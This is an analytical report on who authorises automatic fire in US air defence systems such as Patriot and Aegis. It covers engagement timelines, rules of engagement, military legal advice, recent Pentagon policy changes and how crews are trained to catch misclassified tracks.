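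Doctrine statements give an Aegis crew finer control than a choice between two modes. A narrow statement might cover only fast, low contacts coming straight at the ship from one direction, while a broad one could also cover a friendly jet returning to its carrier. The captain is responsible for the ship's weapons, but the Navy does not publish the values in its doctrine statements or the standing orders under which a watch officer may activate one. Some of the procedures shared by the four services are also not public, because ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023) has appendices on a classified network.

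Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun with its own radars that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. In its automatic setting, it searches, tracks and fires at objects whose movement fits preset threat criteria, though an operator can order it to hold fire. In its manual setting, it prepares the shot, but someone must press the button to fire.

The Army uses a land-based Phalanx against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. Its manual treats these engagements as too urgent for the normal chain of approval, so commanders delegate approval to the lowest level under standing rules. Much of the protection for friendly aircraft then has to come from planning, above all an airspace plan that keeps pilots out of the gun's line of fire. The planner who draws the flight routes may therefore have the most influence over a mistaken shot.

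Israel's Iron Dome predicts where incoming rockets will land, so it can ignore those heading for open ground. Israel has published little about who may change the system's settings, and public accounts do not make clear how far a launch can proceed without an operator's approval.

### Who may order each change

| Change | Who may order it in US forces |
|---|---|
| Theatre rules of engagement | The area air defence commander establishes them for air defence, and the joint force commander approves them |
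| Weapons control status | The area air defence commander or a delegated subordinate |
| A target's identity | The holder of identification authority, normally the highest headquarters able to manage the fight |
| A shot at a particular target | The holder of engagement authority, or the crew in self-defence |
| A unit's alert state, meaning how ready it must be to fire | The senior air defence artillery commander, in coordination with the area and regional or sector commanders |
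| Cut-off operation | Nobody, since it follows from the loss of all links |
| Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic | The Army's published categories of air defence rules name no officer |
| An Aegis doctrine statement | The captain is responsible for the ship, but the detailed delegation is not public |

The gap in the Patriot row is surprising, given how carefully the doctrine covers related rules. The Army's manual lists six categories of air defence rules: self-defence, identification criteria, fire control orders, weapons control status, levels of control and modes of control. The choice between semi-automatic and automatic firing is not one of them. The automatic mode appears there only in the definition of engage hold.

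The area air defence commander writes the engagement procedures, so that officer can probably restrict the use of automatic mode, and Army commanders probably choose it within those limits. A battery commander who has lost all links presumably decides alone. Classified instructions or unit orders may well name the officer who may authorise automatic fire, but outsiders have no public rule for checking whether the right officer authorised it on a particular night.

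### How many seconds does a crew have?

Automatic fire is usually justified by a lack of time, which can be roughly checked against published figures. Bertuccelli gives times for a Patriot engagement, in a sequence he credits to the Army's air and missile defence command. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds. Verifying the launch, the expected impact point and the target's identity takes 10 to 60 seconds. Selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20 seconds. In total, 50 to 100 seconds pass before the interceptor leaves.

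Bertuccelli also gives flight times of three to four minutes for the short-range Al Samoud and six to seven minutes for the longer-range Al Hussein, both Iraqi missiles of the period.

The time available to stop an aircraft is counted differently, because the defenders must usually stop it before it is close enough to release its weapon. The Army calls that distance the keep-out range. Missiles that follow a laser beam generally have a range of less than 10 kilometres, so 10 kilometres can serve as the keep-out range for a jet that carries one. If the jet flies at 900 kilometres an hour, or 250 metres a second, and the radar first detects it 100 kilometres away, it takes 360 seconds to cover the 90 kilometres to that limit. If it flies very low, the curve of the earth may hide it from a ground radar until it is about 40 kilometres away, which leaves 30 kilometres and 120 seconds.

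The jet's speed and both detection distances are assumptions. Real detection distances depend on the target's size and height and on jamming. The drone in the table flies at 250 knots (about 129 metres a second), the upper end of the speed range the Army gives for medium-sized military drones. It crashes into its target, so it must cover the full 40 kilometres.

| Target | Seconds available | Seconds left after the crew's 50 to 100 |
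|---|---|---|
| Al Samoud missile | 180–240 | 80–190 |
| Al Hussein missile | 360–420 | 260–370 |
| Jet first seen at 100 km | 360 | 260–310 |
| Jet first seen at 40 km | 120 | 20–70 |
| Drone first seen at 40 km | About 310 | About 210–260 |

The interceptor must still reach the target in the remaining seconds. The times for ballistic missiles are counted from launch, so a late warning leaves less time than the figures show. Even so, by these figures a prompt crew has time to approve a shot at one Al Samoud. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for direct human participation, but he is referring to the whole process, and a person who could not guide an interceptor might still be able to approve or refuse a shot.

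Verification is much harder when several missiles arrive at once. The Al Samoud's shortest flight time is 180 seconds, and detection and launcher selection take 40 of them. That leaves 140 seconds for verification, the step that needs a person's judgement. A crew that checks missiles one after another can verify two at 60 seconds each, or fourteen at 10 seconds each. Both figures are lower once the interceptor's own flight time is included. Even the faster crew could not verify a salvo of twenty in time unless other batteries shared the work.

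Lack of time is also a poor guide to where automatic fire is safe. Of the targets in the table, the low-flying jet leaves crews the least time, but it is the kind they are most likely to mistake for a friendly aircraft, since both sides may fly the same type.

### Is choosing the mode a decision about the target?

When a battery runs in automatic mode, a human chooses the mode and the area, hours and kinds of target it applies to, instead of deciding on each shot. US policy accepts this in principle, since a commander can exercise the required judgement when deploying the weapon. The earlier decision may be better in some respects. A commander who chooses the mode in advance has time to consult a lawyer, check the day's flights and keep friendly aircraft out of the sector, which an operator with 60 seconds to decide cannot do.

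The harm that delay could cause can also be a reason to allow automatic fire. Bertuccelli compares the thousands of deaths a missile might cause if nobody fires with the fewer than ten deaths if Patriot hits a friendly aircraft by mistake. This compares the worst outcome of failing to fire with a fairly ordinary outcome of firing by mistake. Most ballistic missiles do not kill thousands of people, and the aircraft could be an airliner.

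The main objection is that whoever chose automatic mode hours earlier made no decision about the particular object that appears. The commander approved fire at a class of targets and may never see this one. The operator sees it, but in automatic mode does not have to decide whether it is hostile before the missile launches. If it turns out to be a friendly jet with a failed transponder, no one may ever have judged it to be an enemy.

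Automatic fire is much easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, because the class reveals more about the individual target. Ballistic missiles have a distinctive flight path and no crew, so if the computer has classified the track correctly, a decision at noon to allow automatic fire almost completely covers a missile that arrives at six. The same is true of aircraft only if the commander has closed the airspace to all friendly and civilian flights and the pilots all know it.

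The distinction between missiles and aircraft relies on the computer's label, though. If the radar shows a ballistic missile that isn't there, as happened in one of the 2003 shootdowns, a rule that permits fire only at missiles does not protect a nearby aircraft. Requiring a human order for each shot would not remove the danger either, as the crews of the cruisers USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg fired on the wrong aircraft after a person had decided to fire.

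Armed forces can argue that the operator's veto restores a judgement about the individual target, but that judgement then depends entirely on the operator noticing a wrong label in time. Hawley thinks people are very poor at this kind of monitoring.

Commanders could narrow the gap between the two decisions by attaching conditions to the use of automatic mode. An order might allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, in one sector and until a set hour, and require the crew to return to semi-automatic if friendly aircraft enter the sector. It would then be easier to say that the commander had foreseen the circumstances of a shot, and an investigator could check whether those circumstances still held. The weapons control status already applies to a stated area and time, but the Army's published categories do not require the same for the firing mode.

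## What do rules of engagement and legal advisers control?

Commanders can use rules of engagement to set conditions on automatic fire. These orders can be stricter than the law of war but never looser. For instance, a commander can forbid artillery to fire unless someone has the target in sight, even where the law does not require it, because hitting civilians would do too much political damage. Military lawyers help draft the rules, but commanders issue them and are responsible for them.

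### Standing rules and rules for one mission

The US standing rules of engagement apply to US forces abroad, and to air and sea defence of US territory unless the Secretary of Defense orders otherwise. The Secretary approves the rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. The public version dates from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released it with classified passages removed. The Army's lawyers still used the 2005 rules in their *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020).

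Under the standing rules, unit commanders always have the right and duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This includes defending other US forces nearby, so a battery may normally protect a neighbouring unit unless a commander has narrowed the rule.

Commanders add "supplemental measures" for a particular mission. Measures numbered 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Secretary's approval, and those numbered 100 to 599 let commanders limit force during certain actions. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or carry out a worldwide task, can also add rules for their own region.

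The standing rules are permissive by design, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it needs higher approval or a supplemental measure restricts it. If a mission's rules do not mention automatic mode, a commander may therefore generally use it, provided the weapon's approval covers that use. A headquarters that wants to restrict automatic fire must do so in writing.

Troops guarding US bases work under separate rules for the use of force, which have the opposite default. The troops need the Secretary's approval for any specific weapon or tactic that those rules do not already allow. A gun that shoots down drones over a depot could fall under either set of rules, depending on whether its crew is conducting air defence or base security.

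Other countries write their own rules, and coalitions negotiate common ones. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a public guide to drafting both.

### How a subordinate asks for more latitude

Commanders at any level may tighten the rules without permission but need it to loosen them. The Secretary must still be told of any restriction on rules he has approved. This requirement may discourage caution, because a colonel who bans automatic fire near an airport, for example, has to expect Washington to ask about it.

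Suppose mission rules forbid automatic fire, and a battery captain faces salvos too large for the crew to handle by hand. The captain asks the battalion for an exception, and the request goes up the chain of command until it reaches someone who can grant it. If the measure is reserved to the Secretary, the combatant commander sends the request through the Chairman. For other measures, the combatant commander only has to notify the Secretary. A good request would describe the threat, explain why the current rules fail and propose exact wording with an end date.

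None of this helps a crew that has two minutes to act. Someone has to foresee the salvo and make the request beforehand, and a crew still waiting for an answer can act only in self-defence.

### Turning one rule into settings

Mission rules can restrict when, where and against which kinds of target an automatic function may be used. They can also set the required standard of identification and specify who may approve exceptions.

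Take an invented case. A short-range missile launcher protects a fuel depot on an overseas base against attack drones. It has a radar, a camera and an automatic mode, and an operator can stop any launch. Headquarters issues this rule:

> Between 22:00 and 04:00 local time, the launcher may fire automatically at attack drones heading for the depot, inside the closed airspace within 8 kilometres of it. Radar and camera must both identify the target as a drone. The base defence commander must approve any exception.

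The crew might enter the following settings.

| Part of the rule | Setting | What the setting misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Automatic mode on at 19:00 and off at 01:00, because the console runs on universal time and the base is three hours ahead | A raid that starts at 03:55 local time outlasts the window |
| Area | A circle of 8 kilometres, which must also contain the predicted point of interception, with the sector over a nearby town blocked | Debris can land outside the circle |
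| Kind of target | Speed of 40 to 70 metres a second, height below 1,500 metres, course passing within 500 metres of the depot | Helicopters and light aircraft can fly the same way |
| Identification | No friendly code, and a "drone" label from both sensors with a camera score of at least 0.95; otherwise the system asks the operator | A high score means the object looks like a drone, not that it is hostile |
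| Exceptions | A lock on the settings, with a code that only the base defence commander holds | The code proves who changed a setting, but not that the reason was good |

A drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses the 8 kilometres in 160 seconds. That gives the operator time to check the camera image of one drone. If ten arrive together, the operator has 16 seconds for each, and less after subtracting the interceptor's flight time.

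A medical helicopter flying to the base at 60 metres a second could meet the limits on speed, height and course. Its safety would then depend on the camera and the airspace closure. Suppose the sensors together mislabel one in a thousand harmless aircraft that meet the other limits. If twenty such aircraft cross the circle each night, the launcher will wrongly pick one as a target about once every 50 nights. If the closure cuts that traffic to one a night, the error will happen about once every 1,000 nights. The settings are the same in both cases, so a commander who approves them without asking about air traffic does not know how dangerous they are.

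The crew could also replay radar tracks recorded on earlier nights to see what the launcher would have attacked. A lawyer would probably learn more from watching this than from rereading the rule.

### Can software follow a rule written for people?

One objection to turning rules of engagement into machine settings is that the rules depend on human judgement and lose their meaning as numbers. For example, a radar measures speed and direction, not the purpose that "hostile intent" describes. Carswell, a former military lawyer who became a Red Cross delegate to the US and Canadian armed forces, argues that even the law of war is hard to translate into coherent rules of engagement. Turning those rules into settings adds a second translation, and the people who do it may have no legal training.

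In the depot example, the rule covers attack drones, but the settings cover drones on a certain course at a certain speed. A friendly reconnaissance drone with a broken transponder, flying home past the depot, matches the settings and could be shot down.

The best reply is that nobody has to translate the whole rule into software. Officers can make the difficult judgements in advance, for a place and period in which a few measurable features are enough to identify an attacker. Once they have closed the airspace and told friendly units to keep their drones away, very little that flies near the depot at night is harmless. The software then tests only what it can measure and passes doubtful cases to the operator. Human air defence crews already work partly this way, since their criteria for judging an aircraft hostile include its course and a missing identification code.

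This reply is convincing for the depot, but it weakens as the surroundings become harder to control. A commander can close the airspace over a base but usually cannot empty the roads of a town. If a munition searches for military trucks there, someone has to judge whether a given truck is carrying wounded soldiers and whether the blast would kill too many bystanders. The facts needed for that judgement may become available only after launch. For such targets, the setting that best matches the rule requires a person's approval before the weapon attacks.

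### What combatant commanders must do

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires combatant commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons consistently with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval. The general duties of care and lawful use also apply to these commanders. They must include the weapons in mission planning where appropriate and report, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which needs such weapons might meet.

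Commanders' most specific duty is to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon exempt from senior review in a way that falls outside its exemption without specific approval. Rules of engagement therefore cannot widen what a weapon may do. Even under permissive rules, a command could not use the depot launcher for ambushes without a senior review or a waiver.

Someone at headquarters has to notice the change, though. It might involve only a new location and a few altered settings, and the directive does not require the command to log such changes or appoint an officer to check for them.

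Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI deciding which targets to hit. He told a conference in Tampa that people would first need to be confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. If the planned Autonomous Warfare Command only builds and supplies weapons, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes, the commanders who use them will keep their duties in the field.

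### Advice on an operation and review of a weapon

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Conventions and the Protocol and on instructing their troops in them. The article does not require a lawyer with every crew or oblige commanders to follow the advice.

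The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though its own rules have much the same effect. The Pentagon's law of war directive calls for qualified legal advisers at all levels of command during the planning and conduct of operations. Federal law also forbids defence officials to interfere with the independent advice that judge advocates, the services' uniformed lawyers, give to commanders.

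Before a service acquires a weapon, lawyers review whether anyone could lawfully use it as intended. During an operation, a lawyer advises on whether the commander may use it at a given time and place against specific targets, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. For the depot, the lawyer would check the flight schedule, the blocked sector over the town and the wording of the exception.

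With an autonomous weapon, the operational lawyer needs facts from the testing behind that review, above all what the weapon tends to mistake for a target. The directive's training rules cover operators and commanders but do not mention the lawyers who advise them. But according to the Army's handbook, judge advocates should learn what weapons can and cannot do and should "speak the same language" as operators.

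Lawyers have the most influence while officers are drafting the rules of engagement and choosing the weapon's settings. A headquarters that calls a lawyer only after an alarm has waited too long, because a lawyer cannot usefully contribute to a decision that takes 16 seconds.

### What changed for military lawyers and engagement rules

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in his first weeks in office in 2025. He called them "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", according to Defense One (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reported that he has also called judge advocates "jagoffs".

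In March 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to divide legal work between judge advocates and civilian general counsels. The order, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), was issued by the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Pentagon. It recommends leaving operational law and the law of armed conflict with judge advocates, and any changes must preserve their statutory independence. These terms are milder than the fears described in Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), where current and former military lawyers worried that he would gut legal oversight. Olay's *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (2026) reports his argument that civilian work had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in the field. If the services follow the order's text, commanders could get more legal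 help in the field.

The recommended division leaves it unclear who should handle the legal review of a new autonomous weapon. It assigns acquisition law to the general counsels and the law of armed conflict to the judge advocates, but these reviews involve both areas of law, and the table that divides the work does not list them. The services had until 11 September to carry out any changes.

Other decisions appear to conflict with the stated aim. The administration moved dozens of military lawyers into temporary jobs as immigration judges and special attorneys, and Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited the practice (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). Senator Elizabeth Warren's provision in the annual defence bill, which had bipartisan support, would have these transfers examined (Novelly, 2026, *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian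 roles would be probed*).

In May Hegseth created a panel to review the whole military legal system, including the advice that lawyers give to commanders. The panel reports to him, whereas the independent panel he disbanded in 2025 reported to Congress, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and military lawyer, said Hegseth had "offered no evidence" that lawyers slow battlefield decisions. No public case shows that these changes altered the advice given to an air defence or drone unit. Lawyers who have watched superiors lose their jobs may still be slower to object, and outsiders would rarely see it.

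Changes to the rules of engagement themselves are harder to trace. Hegseth told senior officers at Quantico in September 2025 that he wanted to end overbearing rules of engagement, but the Pentagon has published no new standing rules, and the rules for particular missions are usually classified. The complaint predates his tenure. *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, published in December 2024 by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, described how restrictive peacetime rules had spread into wartime operations. In his counter-drone memorandum of September 2026, Hegseth left the rules on operational use unchanged but told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

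### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the April 2026 edition, which is unclassified but which the Pentagon neither announced nor released. The public can read only the 2018 edition.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Patriot crews already work roughly this way when they use automatic mode against missiles. The move would extend this arrangement to targeting in general, where commanders cannot count on closed airspace or a distinctive flight path.

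The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The reply describes present practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. But the reply does not define "critical", and a commander who approved a list of settings could also claim to be in charge of what the software attacks 12 hours later.

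The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders stay responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool they use. The new edition has more on reducing civilian harm. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. However, a Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to a multi-year review.

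Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent some mistakes. For example, software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. The doctrine concludes that decisions made with AI require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. A planner who wants to let software start an attack must look for limits in Directive 3000.09 and the mission's rules of engagement.

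## How are air defence crews trained and certified?

Rules of engagement protect a mislabelled friendly aircraft only if someone at the console notices the mistake. Patriot soldiers learn to catch such mistakes first in Army schools and then in their units, where crews must pass graded tests before they can take on a real mission.

### What supervisory control asks of a crew

In supervisory control, an operator gives instructions to a computer and receives information from it, while the computer runs the radar and launchers. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco point out in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006) that designers usually automate a task because they expect a computer to do it better than a person. They then leave a person at the console to overrule the computer when it is wrong, which assumes that the person can recognise its mistakes.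 Often the operator can do this only by knowing something the computer has not taken into account, for instance that the "missile" on the screen is flying along a route reserved for returning jets.

Such moments are rare. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", as Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars*. Experiments support his worry that people are poor at watching for rare faults. Crews also need what psychologists call situation awareness, which means seeing what is in the sky, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. A soldier can watch the screen closely for a whole shift and still not realise that a ballistic missile on it needs checking if no other radar has reported it.

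Aegis crews have a similar task because they must keep track of which doctrine statements are active. The US Navy spent more than ten years studying these crews after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hawley and Mares (2007) report in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams for Air* that the Navy concluded that good decisions depend on situation awareness, which in turn depends on technical and tactical expertise. Better displays cannot make up for weak skills. The Navy also decided that Aegis training should teach people to handle situations outside their drills, and that ships should train whole teams as well as individuals.

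These findings contradict the common belief that a more automated weapon needs less-skilled operators. Operators who may have to overrule the software must understand how it reaches its decisions, but they get less practice at the basic tasks because the software now does them.

### From school to the console

Between 2014 and 2016, researchers for the US Army Research Institute interviewed 55 trainers and leaders and watched Patriot crews at work. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes three ways soldiers become Patriot console operators. The course lengths are from that period and may have changed.

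| Trainee | School course | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Enlisted operator | 20 weeks | Running and maintaining Patriot, identifying targets, basic tactics |
| Warrant officer, a technical specialist who is usually a former Patriot sergeant | 35 weeks | Tactics, maintenance and logistics, with a pass mark of 80 per cent |
| Lieutenant | About 18 weeks | Six weeks of general officer training, then 12 weeks on air defence, of which Patriot is only a part |

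Lieutenants have the shortest course, and few have worked in air defence before. Most go to units that don't use Patriot, so the course only familiarises them with the system. Yet the tactical control officer, who decides whether to fire, is usually a lieutenant or a warrant officer, and every one the researchers saw on duty was a lieutenant. That officer may therefore have had less formal training on Patriot than the assistant in the next seat.

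That assistant should normally be a sergeant or staff sergeant. The researchers found specialists, a more junior rank, in the post, and in one case a private routinely did the job. A third soldier handles communications and is not an air defender by trade, but in good crews also warns the others of changes they might miss.

### Twelve gunnery tables

Crews work through twelve "gunnery tables", or graded sets of tasks, in their units. Tables I to IV cover basic skills, V to VIII intermediate skills and IX to XII advanced skills. A parallel scale of individual skill levels keeps soldiers from attempting air battle tasks that are too hard for them. Crews often repeat a drill until they can do it properly.

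Table VIII is the most important threshold because passing it qualifies a Patriot unit to deploy. DVIDS, the US military's media service, quoted an evaluator at Fort Hood in Texas as saying that passing shows a unit is ready for a real mission anywhere in the world. However, the Army described it in September 2025 as an intermediate certification (ShirleyJones (2025), in *Chief Explains Air Defense Artillery Table VIII*). Crews must show every year that they have mastered its tasks, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024).

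Many of those tasks, such as reloading launchers, have little to do with deciding whether to shoot. When a battery practised for Table VIII in April 2026, its soldiers worked on moving, setting up and taking down launchers, radar and antennas quickly, according to DVIDS's *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA highlights the importance of Table* (2026). These skills matter because a battery that moves slowly is easy to hit. But a pass on Table VIII covers both these skills and the air battle, so an outsider cannot tell from the certificate alone how well the crew would judge a doubtful track.

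A battery needs at least two certified crews, and could need three for round-the-clock duty in eight-hour shifts. Graves and colleagues write that the two main crews should have passed both Table VIII and Table XII. Table XII, the advanced level, seems to have been less common in practice. The U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight* describes one battery as the first in the Pacific to complete the collective Table XII certification, so other batteries there had apparently served without it.

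### Who trains the crews and who tests them

Batteries train their own crews up to the middle of the scale. The Army has no official post for a battery trainer, so commanders give the work to a lieutenant or sergeant on top of other duties. Some commanders choose carefully, but many trainers get little preparation and rely on their own experience or whatever material the battery already has. A few have completed the ten-week Master Gunner course, which teaches sergeants to plan and evaluate gunnery training. The course has a 72 per cent pass rate.

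Before an overseas mission, evaluators from outside the battalion test the crews. They belong to a team known as SPEAR at the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which also certifies units for their wartime missions. The team includes experts from several Patriot battalions, and retired Patriot specialists run its simulators.

Graves and colleagues watched two SPEAR events. Crews fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, while role players acted as higher headquarters. The scenarios used the rules of engagement and likely enemy weapons of the coming mission, and sometimes included broken communications or a chemical attack. Simulator staff could also add unexpected events mid-battle. After each battle, the crew and observers reviewed what had gone wrong, and later battles tested the same weakness again. An event could last up to two weeks, sometimes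 with a break for more training at home.

SPEAR comes much closer than a drill to testing whether a crew can cope with surprise. But it is held late, when the unit is about to leave, and crews must already have the skills to benefit from it.

Patriot crews also depend on people outside the battery, especially the Army fire control officers who link them to the Air Force. Spartan Shield 25-2, a 2025 exercise in Europe, certified some of these officers for deployment. According to Aviano Air Base's *Eyes on the skies*, one instructor called the exercise their only chance to train with the Air Force's control centres outside real operations. Having so few chances to practise is a weakness, because a battery's permission to fire at an aircraft may have to come through these officers.

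### The duty to certify judgement

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for certifying operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which include Patriot and Aegis. Training must cover the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics so that operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force and follow the law and the rules of engagement.

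The services must also review their training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive requires certification only for operators, although a commander who orders automatic fire may affect the result more than the soldier watching the screen.

The directive does not prescribe a test, a minimum number of training hours or a renewal interval. For Patriot, the gunnery tables and SPEAR are the closest thing to proof that a crew can exercise judgement, so their value depends on how often they give the crew reason to doubt the system.

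One surprise per exercise shows little about a crew's judgement. As an invented example, suppose a weak crew notices half of all wrong labels, a strong crew notices 90 per cent, and every label is equally hard to spot. If evaluators plant one wrong label, the weak crew has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If they plant five in separate battles and require the crew to catch at least four, the weak crew passes about 19 per cent of the time and the strong crew about 92 per cent. A service that wanted to certify judgement would need something like this repetition.

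### Drills and adaptive expertise

The main criticism of Patriot training comes from the Army itself. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the human factors involved. In the summer and autumn of 2004, a team led by John Hawley read the official inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, and observed Patriot training and operations. The team reported that October, and several more studies followed.

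*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the team's explanation of why crews were inclined, by 2003, to trust the machine without question. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Designers had automated as much as they could without working out what the operators would still have to do. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Units trained for air battles by mastering a routine, much as they trained to set up equipment. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew posts. The Army's own board of inquiry likewise criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement.

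Hawley and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of skill. Routine expertise is the ability to perform known steps quickly and in the right order, and it is enough when the system works as it should. Adaptive expertise is the ability to recognise that something does not fit and work out what to do about it. It builds on routine expertise, so crews still need drills. But a crew that performs its drills perfectly, and whose evaluators test only drills, may wrongly believe it is ready for combat. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley adds that before 2003 units focused too much on getting crews certified for the duty rota and too little on building their skill.

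Hawley and Mares think adding the mistakes of 2003 to the training scenarios is not enough, since the next failure will probably look different. They want crews to learn that the software is usually but not always right, and to avoid both blind faith and a general mistrust that could lead an operator to let a real missile through.

The 2004 case study relied on documents, interviews and observation, so it cannot show how much of the blame belongs to training and how much to software or staffing. Vane also asked how the branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, which partly assumes the answer, and Hawley was a long-standing critic of automatic mode. Even so, the board of inquiry and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about training. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios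 with "unbriefed surprises".

### Completed training, missed goals

The Army soon had a chance to do better when it prepared a unit, from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, to test Post-Deployment Build 6, a software upgrade it had developed to correct many of the problems seen in 2003. Hawley's team was an official evaluator of how well the system suited its users.

Hawley and Mares report that the unit completed its training events but that individuals and crews missed their performance objectives, a failure that attendance records would not have shown. Neither the course that came with the new equipment nor the unit's later collective training dealt adequately with problems the team had already described. This evidence comes from one unit preparing for one test, and the observers who judged the training had recommended a different kind. It is still useful because the Army knew by then that training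 was a problem and had good reason to get this course right.

The team then worked with the Air Defense School to build a demonstration of better training, with its own equipment, lessons and expert instructors, as Hawley recounts in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). They tried it on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. The training relied on deliberate practice, or repeated work on specific weaknesses with expert feedback, and Hawley says the results were positive. Units could then buy additional training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise the teaching, which the team considered far more important than the equipment.

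Staff at an advanced training facility told the team that crews often arrived needing extensive remedial lessons. The gap was in the intermediate tables, in the middle of the training sequence. After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, similarly found that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Turnover makes this harder to fix. Research on expertise suggests that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become fully competent. But Patriot units constantly lose people to transfers, promotions and the demands of war, and the Army's personnel system makes it hard to keep a crew together. A longer course would help less if its graduates moved to another job a year later.

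By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had trainees practise on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them how to question the system's classification of a target. But the training had not become substantially longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script.

The Army also created a Patriot Top Gun course for selected officers, partly because of its experience in the Iraq war. The six-week course aims to produce "adaptive officers", according to the U.S. Army's *Individual Student Assessment Plan* (2022), but it ends with students presenting a missile defence plan. Fort Sill's *ADA Patriot Top Gun Course* states that the course does not teach air battle management. Graduates should be better at placing batteries and training their units, which may help crews indirectly.

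### Can a laptop teach judgement?

Graves and colleagues agreed with much of Hawley's criticism and noted that repeating drills mainly teaches soldiers to remember and apply procedures. They built their Cognitive Skills Trainer to give new operators some of the experience that the drills leave out.

The program presents a fictional war in the south-eastern United States, using only unclassified information. Soldiers look at still images of a radar screen with a summary of the situation, choose or rank their actions, and mark the facts that influenced their decisions. The program has one beginner module, one intermediate module and three advanced ones. In the later modules, soldiers must make several decisions before they get any feedback.

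Since the problems have no single right answer, the program compares each soldier's choices with those a panel of Patriot specialists agreed on. Suppose that, of five possible actions, the experts rank A first, C second and E third. Unranked actions, here B and D, count as fourth. A soldier who picks A, C and then D has put D one place too high and E one place too low. The program squares each difference and adds the squares, giving 1 + 1 = 2. The worst possible score for this question is 26, so the soldier deviates by about 8 per cent and the answer counts as "similar" to the experts'. A soldier who ranks D first, E second and B third scores 24, or 92 per cent, which counts as "dissimilar".

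Twenty soldiers from a brigade at Fort Bragg in North Carolina tried the program for a little over two hours on average. Sixteen were enlisted operators and four were warrant officers. None was a lieutenant, although the officer who makes the firing decision is often a lieutenant. Eleven of the twenty had been in their current assignment for six months or less.

Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the beginner module to 64 per cent in the intermediate one, and to between 42 and 53 per cent in the advanced modules. Most of the soldiers had already passed Table VIII or a higher level, so crews the Army considered ready for real missions agreed with its experts only about half the time on the hardest problems. The scores measure agreement with a small panel, not how often crews would make a fatal mistake, and some soldiers followed different procedures in their own units or disputed the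 experts' reasoning.

The soldiers also rated their own skills from 0 to 7 before and after the training. Their ratings rose by a statistically significant amount in six of eleven areas, such as setting priorities and anticipating what hostile aircraft would do. Their rating for countering wrongly classified tracks, the skill most relevant to friendly fire, rose from 3.72 to 4.33, but the researchers did not count that gain as significant. Before the session, only six of the twenty said their Patriot training always required them to deal with such errors, and three said it never did.

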